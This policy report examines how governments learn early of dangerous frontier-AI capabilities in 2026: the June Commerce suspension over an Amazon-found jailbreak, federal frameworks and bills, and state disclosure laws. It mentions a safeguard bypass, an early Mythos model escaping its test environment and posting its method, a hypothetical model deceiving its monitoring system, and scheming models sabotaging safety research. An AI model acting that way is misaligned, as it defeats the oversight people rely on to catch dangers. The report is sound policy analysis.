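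Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take any capability away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist, read Amazon's report and also thought the reaction was out of proportion. The researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day.

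David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in response that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also relays a report that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the same bypass, though it was unclear what evidence it had. Anthropic told reporters that the White House had never raised this with the company.

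The officials' worry is easier to defend if it was about what else might get through the safeguards. A narrow bypass does little damage, but it shows that the safeguards have a gap, and this model was better at hacking than any other on sale. But Anthropic had said at launch that some gaps were inevitable. If any narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could keep a frontier model on the market.

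Officials and Anthropic had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on ease of discovery, since Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic has not explained how it would combine the scores, so the two sides could still have disagreed about this case even if they had used the measure.

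#### How access returned

On 26 June, the department let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The approved list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

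Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

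### Whether earlier knowledge would have helped

The government had apparently tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Anthropic's statement says that groups including the government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release date several times and heard no objection. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, but the administration's main complaint was that Anthropic had not taken the jailbreak seriously. Officials had known about the underlying capability since at least April, when Anthropic briefed them on Mythos Preview.

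The government had early awareness in the usual sense, but it had not decided in advance which results would justify stopping a release. The people who took Amazon's call were also not the people who tested the safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter followed an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). However, Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. At least one of these accounts is probably incomplete.

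A longer review might still have caught this bypass. Amazon reported it two days after the release, and Anthropic needed another 19 days to fix it and satisfy the government. Those 21 days would have fit into the 30-day review if Amazon or an equally good team had taken part. Anthropic would then have fixed the bypass before launch, and no customers would have lost a product they were using.

OpenAI's experience supports this. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. The limited launch was on 26 June and the general launch on 9 July. OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable, but waiting 13 days for a new product is much less disruptive to customers than losing one.

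No review before release can find everything, though, because far more people test a model once it is public. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain jailbreak in a month, ten teams working independently have a 40 per cent chance between them, and 100 teams have a 99 per cent chance. Some jailbreaks will therefore be found only after release, however good the review was, so the government and the developer need to agree beforehand how they will respond. Earlier knowledge would probably have made the June dispute less damaging, but it would not have settled how much risk was acceptable.

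### Power exercised by letter

The department did not formally consult other agencies before sending the letter, and Kessler told the committee that the law did not require it to. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already raised questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives. They asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the 2018 statute requires.

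These were fair questions. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow some military uses of its models, and some people suspected that the government was punishing it. Sacks denied any connection, and there is no public proof of one. But when a letter is private and states no criteria, an honest official cannot rebut the suspicion, and other developers cannot tell what to avoid.

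Speed is the main argument for such a power. A government that learns that criminals can misuse a new model should not have to wait months for a new regulation. That justifies a short emergency suspension, perhaps for two weeks, but not an indefinite ban that one official can adjust at will. After the suspension, officials would have to publish their reasons or convince a judge.

The most important question for early awareness is whether companies will now tell the government less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage them from being open about their models. So far the visible effect has been the opposite, since Anthropic promised more access, though it had little choice. An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and Kessler told Congress that his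 bureau had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the June order's pathway. Developers will probably keep submitting models under these conditions, but they may be more careful about what they put in writing and slower to run tests whose results could get a model banned.

The suspension also affected countries that had no part in the decision. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can shut it off. Allies that rely on American developers for warnings and defensive tools now have a reason to want their own, even if those are worse.

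### The unpublished framework of August

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official argued that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. On 4 August, officials went through the text with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

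Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day period, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Several offices would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

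That last request makes the tests more accurate, since further training can change what a model can do, but it also delays the warning. Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer report the first precursor capability, perhaps months before the model is finished. The framework would provide both early warning and more accurate tests if companies sent a short notice early and the nearly finished model later.

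The limit on employees is more surprising. Fortune (2026) observed that it seems to restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which earlier rules had mostly ignored. If officials enforce the limit strictly, a developer whose engineers rely on the new model to build the next one would lose some research time as well as sales during a delay. The developer would then have a reason to submit the model only after using it internally for as long as it wanted.

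#### Why leave out open models?

The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

There are practical reasons for excluding open models. The best ones are Chinese, and their developers are very unlikely to submit them to the NSA. American open models are less capable, so a review would burden smaller companies and might send customers to Chinese competitors. CAISI can also test an open model after its release without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. These reasons are good while American open models remain behind, but they would be very weak for an open model that matched Mythos 5. The exclusion, as reported, would still apply to such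 a model.

Some of the companies exempted by the exclusion are unhappy with it. Fortune reported that they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

#### Secret rules

In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy weakens a scheme that depends on companies volunteering. Those that had no briefing may not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be volunteering for, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

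Keeping a particular model's weaknesses secret protects the public, but it is much harder to justify hiding how long a review takes, which office runs it or how a company can appeal on security grounds. In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. The text would tell an attacker little beyond what people at the briefings had already told reporters.

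### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump signed an order and an accord. The order, which has no bearing on safety, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord is a voluntary agreement that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI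 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord is broader than the June order because it includes biology and covers models during training. But an auditor who discovered a dangerous capability would report it to the company's own board, and the accord's four layers do not include a report to CAISI, CISA or the public. The accord may well make companies more careful, but it does almost nothing to help the hospitals and software makers that have to prepare.

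*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies already took or had promised several of the steps. Trump spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee the arrangement. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time", and Amodei described it as only a start. Trump's view that day was that America was ahead of China and should not stifle the technology with regulation. The accord fits that view because outside audits by a company's own contractor need not delay a release.

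### Two bills

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. That draft would bring a narrower range of matters to the government's attention and set a demanding test for blocking a release.

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the department about any imminent risk they found involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

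Seventy-two hours is a short deadline, but it starts only once a risk is imminent. A precursor capability is by definition not an imminent risk, so an evaluator would not have to report one. The developer could also pay the evaluator, provided that the fee did not depend on the results. That condition prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but a developer could still hire a more lenient firm next time, and evaluators will know this. Having the department assign evaluators, with developers still paying, would largely solve this problem.

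*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines serious events more broadly. In its July text, a "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke it. Because none of these has to cause injury or damage first, the definition is a better basis for early warning than a test of imminent disaster. However, all three are incidents that have already happened, rather than abilities found in a test.

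CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's draft bill sets the threshold for blocking a release at a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The department would have to ask a judge to stop the model. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) approves of a court-enforceable test but expects the outcome to depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

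Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of enabling a cyberattack that would cause $20 billion in damage. The possible damage is 20 times the $1 billion limit, but the expected damage is $200 million, a fifth of the limit. A judge might block the model based on the possible damage, but would not based on the expected damage. Nobody can say when the attack would happen, so a judge who read "imminent" strictly would probably allow the model's release.

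On the public evidence, the June suspension would almost certainly have failed this test, which counts in the draft's favour for anyone who thinks the suspension was arbitrary. Hashim (2026), however, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. He is probably right about that, since the government's current power has hardly any defined limits. But that power might not survive a lawsuit, so it is unsafe to rely on in an emergency. A better bill would keep the judge's role but lower the standard, for example by allowing a short suspension whenever a developer refused to let evaluators finish their work.

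Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a text a leading developer offers to Congress becomes a starting point for bargaining. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

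Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, so a developer that discovered a dangerous capability still had no general federal duty to report it before release. The Commerce Department continued to claim the power to restrict a model by private letter.

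## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

With no federal reporting duty, three states have passed their own disclosure laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Most of the duties in these laws begin on release day or after an incident. The main exception is a confidential report to California on the risks of models that companies use internally.

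### What the laws require

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into two runs, as the proposed federal rule of 2024 might have allowed. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

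The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

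Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for these risks and reduce them. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without publishing any test results. It would have to report serious incidents to the state, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

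New York's law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists most of the differences between the two laws.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with the state | None | Large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
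| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Changes to the rules | The legislature, on officials' advice | Regulators can write rules themselves |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Illinois uses nearly identical definitions but also requires independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Advocates wanted audits in California and New York too but failed to get them. Illinois and California both require companies to run an anonymous reporting process for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety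 Law* (2026) cites these requirements to argue that Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers.

Cost is a weak objection to California's law, SB 53. A company can comply by putting the required information in its system card, which leading developers publish anyway. Even the free-market Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, prefers SB 53 to the heavier bill that the governor vetoed the year before, though it expects the law's value to depend on how the state carries it out. The audits in Illinois will cost more, but they apply to companies with over half a billion dollars in revenue.

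### One model under California's law

Suppose a large developer starts training a model in January 2026 and sends California a summary of internal-use risks at the end of each quarter. As in the earlier example, it discovers a dangerous cyber capability 90 days before release.

| Date | Event | What the state learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Training begins | Nothing | Nothing |
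| 1 March | Staff start using an early version | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 March | Tests show that the model can find unknown flaws and write attacks | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | First quarterly summary | Internal-use risks assessed so far | Nothing |
| 18 June | Release | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| 30 June | Second quarterly summary | Internal-use risks assessed since March | Nothing |
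| 1 September | Company discovers that the model has deceived its monitoring system, materially increasing catastrophic risk | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 16 September | Deadline for the incident report | Description of the incident | Nothing |
| 2027 | State's annual report | | Anonymised, combined information about incidents |

If the company finishes assessing the cyber capability by 31 March, the state could hear about it 79 days before release. If the assessment takes until 10 April, the company may not have to report it until 30 June, 12 days after release. The average wait for a finding made at a random point in the quarter is about 45 days. If companies had to report within a fixed number of days of the finding, as in the EU's notice, the delay would not depend on when in the quarter the finding was made.

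The legislature wrote that reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but discovering a capability is not an incident under the Act. An incident requires that someone has already been hurt or that a large disaster has happened. The only exception is deception like that in the example, when it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

The most surprising omission is that developers have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft can quickly give attackers a dangerous capability, so defenders need to hear about it immediately. New York's definition has the same limit, while the FRONTIER Act in Congress would count the theft itself as an incident.

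The transparency report is due when a developer first makes a model available to others for use. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so a company can send an unreleased model to UK AISI without publishing anything. This exception is sensible because a duty to publish before such testing would discourage it. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but each developer decides in its own framework what "substantially" means. That decision can matter a lot, since the newer version of Mythos Preview completed an industrial attack simulation that the first version had failed.

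### Reports on internal use

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its conclusions about the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. Such risks include a model getting around its developer's oversight or attacking another network while the company's staff are using it. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses and explains in writing.

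Of California's duties, this one comes closest to providing early awareness, because it applies whether or not the company ever releases the model. Officials who compared several companies' summaries might also notice a problem they share. But the duty covers only the dangers of a company's own use of its model. Suppose the model in the example could help a novice make a pathogen. The company's engineers are unlikely to try this, so an honest summary might rate the internal risk as low and leave out the biological finding. The state would then learn about the finding at the same time as the public, on release day.

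Officials can also do little about an alarming summary. The Act lets them pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not mention passing on internal-use summaries, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. This protects company secrets well, but a warning about a model's hacking ability might never reach CISA, let alone a hospital. The legislature could fix this by allowing the office to share a version without the sensitive details.

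Employees can warn the state sooner, and SB 53 protects those who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the Act. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

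### What companies can leave vague or redact

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no specific standards for the published documents and requires developers to disclose only whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore cover every required topic and still reveal very little. The penalties make this worse, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for a week before internal use.

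Developers can also weaken a framework after publishing it, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That should deter companies from inventing tests, but it won't make them give specifics. It would help more to require a short list of facts about each test, such as its date, the model version, the score, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

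Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, and the Act lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect them, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the Act sets up no routine check of the redactions, so an excessive one could easily go unnoticed. Letting an official or an auditor read a sample of the full documents would solve this without publishing anything.

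Companies might also challenge the laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but are more suspicious of rules that demand opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled material such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as disputed.

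The states have the better argument when they require companies to disclose test results and safeguards, which are facts about a product and its dangers. Requiring an open-ended account of a company's approach to risk is easier to challenge, although SB 53 does not dictate that approach. The short list of facts might therefore be easier to defend in court and more useful to readers.

### The first year in California

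The Act keeps most of what companies told the state in 2026 from the public. It exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. The first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, and the Act does not require any public report on internal-use summaries, even of how many the state received.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, and the company published the model's system card on 7 April, when the first partners had access. During those 42 days, SB 53 required at most a confidential summary. If Anthropic submitted one at the end of March, the Office of Emergency Services could have heard about the model a week before the announcement.

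California's cybersecurity centre, part of that same office, published its bulletin on Mythos three weeks after the announcement and got the release date wrong. The mistake may have been an ordinary slip, and the need-to-know rule may have kept a summary from the bulletin's writers. There is no sign that the Act gave the state's cyber defenders early warning. The Act also did not clearly require a report when an early version of Mythos escaped a test environment and posted its method online. Nobody was hurt, so the episode counted as an incident only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

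In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study of California's law by 13 writers. *Trust but Verify* supports the law's basic bargain, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. But it treats several questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Ten months after the law took effect, the state's ability to check companies' claims still lagged behind its reliance on them.

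*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Agreement between these two institutions is good evidence that the approach has broad support, but not that the disclosures are accurate.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law's main weakness is in checking whether disclosures are accurate. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share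 for the leading developers. The EU can fine a company 3 per cent of its turnover. Bad publicity may worry companies more than the fine, but someone has to discover the violation first.

### New York's registration portal

On 10 November 2026, New York opened a website where large developers must register by 1 January. A new office called DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it. The register shows officials which companies to expect reports from, so they can notice when one doesn't report. California has no such register. But because companies register themselves rather than each new model, registration gives no warning of what a company's next model can do.

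New York is still building its capacity to understand the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and public funds, that will evaluate advanced models independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. With good testers, New York could check some of the claims that California mostly has to accept without verification.

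A state spokesperson would not tell reporters what action New York might take against companies that fail to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

New York also keeps incident reports out of its public records system. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, so that each state would not have to build its own channel. A hospital in Ohio would benefit only if Ohio's officials could then use the report to advise it.

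### Differing rules and federal pre-emption

The three laws mainly require developers to publish and report. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, can meet both California's and New York's deadlines. Opponents of state AI laws warn that companies will face 50 sets of conflicting rules. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that developers can't afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's demands would shape the model everyone uses. This is a serious objection to rules about how to train a model, but it has little force against requirements to publish and report.

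The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* finds that state AI laws passed between 2023 and 2025 show a growing consensus that could serve as a model for a federal law. The three frontier laws fit that description fairly well, but they could still diverge because New York's regulators can write new rules and California must review its definitions every year.

A related objection comes from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which courts read as barring states from excessively burdening trade between states. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Their argument would be stronger against a state that tried to block a model nationwide. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California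 keep strict rules on pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost, and publishing a safety report is a much lighter burden.

Congress could settle the matter through pre-emption, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws. President Trump tried to weaken state rules by executive order a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct officials to challenge one. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns companies that such challenges remain possible.

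The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act earlier drafted a Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal proposal for frontier safety so far, but thought that, as written, its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead wants a single pre-emptive statute, on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

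Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a compromise proposed by OpenAI, which calls it "reverse federalism". Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. This would give companies one set of rules and extend the duties to the whole country, but if Congress copied the state laws unchanged, it would also copy their weaknesses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that succeeded were modest and mirrored what industry already did, so a federal copy would mostly require what leading developers do voluntarily.

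Federal pre-emption would most damage early awareness if it removed California's internal-use reports and whistleblower protections without replacing them, since both can help officials learn of dangers before a release. A federal law that required similar reports, let officials share them with defenders and set a deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities would be better than all three state laws. Congress need not override the states to prevent duplicate paperwork, because SB 53 already lets California accept incident reporting under a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as its own rules, even if the reports never go to the state.

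## Models used inside companies and the incident reports of autumn 2026

State laws and Europe's model report mostly leave disclosure until release, but a company's staff can use a model before then to write code, run experiments and build the next model. They can do this for months, or indefinitely if the company never releases the model, in which case a disclosure duty tied to release never applies.

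### What a release trigger misses

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to product law, which rests on the assumptions that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers. Internal use doesn't fit these assumptions, and some rules don't make clear whether they cover it. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but a company could argue that the Act's research exemption applies to a model that only helps to build other models. The Senate bill that would fine developers at least $1 million a day for skipping a federal evaluation programme has a clearer gap, because officials could enforce it only after a company released the model to outsiders.

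Internal models also change constantly. Customers want a stable version, but a company's own engineers can retrain a model whenever they like. If they update it weekly, a quarterly summary of its risks covers about 13 versions. Kwon and Casper add that California and New York require only summaries of internal risks, without the test data, so officials cannot check the conclusions.

Officials may not even know which model to ask about, because a model used only inside a company doesn't attract the reviews, complaints and researchers trying to break it that a model on sale does. It leaves no trace outside the company unless an employee talks or the model does something to an outside system.

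There is a reasonable case for lighter rules inside companies, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is much less dangerous in the hands of a few thousand known employees than in everyone's. But companies often give their staff versions that comply with any request, and may let a model run code on their servers or start training runs, which they would never allow a customer to do. Internal use therefore reduces the danger from malicious strangers but increases the danger from disloyal employees and from the model's own actions.

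A company's rivals will still catch up, however careful it is. Suppose it uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a downloadable rival follows four to seven months after the release, in line with recent measurements. Defenders told about the model at the start of internal use would have 10 to 13 months before the rival arrives, compared with four to seven if they were told on release day. If the company never releases the model, defenders may first hear of the capability when the rival launches. The rival might take longer in that case, since its developers could not study the original model's answers.

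### Why the strongest models may stay inside

In 2024, Pistillo and Stix proposed reporting precursor capabilities. The following April, they and other researchers predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would first use their most advanced AI systems internally, and might never release a growing number of them (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025).

The argument starts with AI researchers, the industry's scarcest workers. A company that automates part of their work can build its next model faster, use that model to automate more of the work, and widen its lead over competitors. Selling the model earns money but also lets competitors use it. The further ahead a company gets, the more it may prefer to keep its best model to itself.

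Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A scheming model could help build its own successors, or even do the safety research meant to catch it. Research could also accelerate without outsiders knowing, until one company had enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before governments could prepare.

The proposed remedy most relevant to early awareness is a system card that the company writes before internal use begins and shares with relevant government agencies and cleared staff. It would cover the system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. Governments might offer companies that take part access to energy and better security as an incentive. Rules on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals are a precedent, since they can apply to work inside an organisation before it sells anything.

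New laws may not be necessary. The researchers reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. But a company facing a fine would argue for the narrower meaning, and a court might agree.

The prediction's weak point was the motive. Frontier models are expensive to train, and a company that stopped selling its best ones would lose much of the income that pays for the next. By late 2026, however, safety concerns had given companies a different reason to hold models back. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer believe the companies can release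 these models safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Unnamed employees in the middle of an internal argument may overstate their case, but part of the gap between internal and released models is public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Officials who know only the models on sale are therefore working from out-of-date evidence.

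The companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Under one version, outsiders would get narrower products in fields such as science and mathematics, and duties tied to release would apply only to those weaker products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Delaying a release is sensible if a company cannot control the model, but it lengthens the period in which only the company knows what the model can do.

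### Two proposals for earlier disclosure

In 2024 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that AI developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans, while the model is still in development. Pistillo and Stix's reports would start earlier, with precursors, but would go confidentially to a few government institutes. A public announcement would reach hospitals and software makers directly.

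The developer could leave out how it built the model, so rivals would learn only that someone has the capability, though that may be enough to make them hurry. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company, but this would give the company little protection. If only five developers could have done it, each rival would know that it was one of the other four, and even a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Relying on companies' own plans is a bigger weakness, because a company with a vague plan would have little to announce.

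In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a different proposal. Its framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving the federal government a closer look at that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This information is mainly about the speed of AI research. If officials expect a dangerous capability in 12 months and AI then doubles the pace of research, the capability arrives in six months, which leaves defenders who need 180 days almost no time to spare.

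The easiest figure to report is the share of code that AI writes. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that it was about 90 per cent at Anthropic. That does not make research ten times as fast, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 60 + 4 = 64 per cent of the original time, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. Officials would learn more from how long similar projects take, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and which decisions AI makes without a person's approval.

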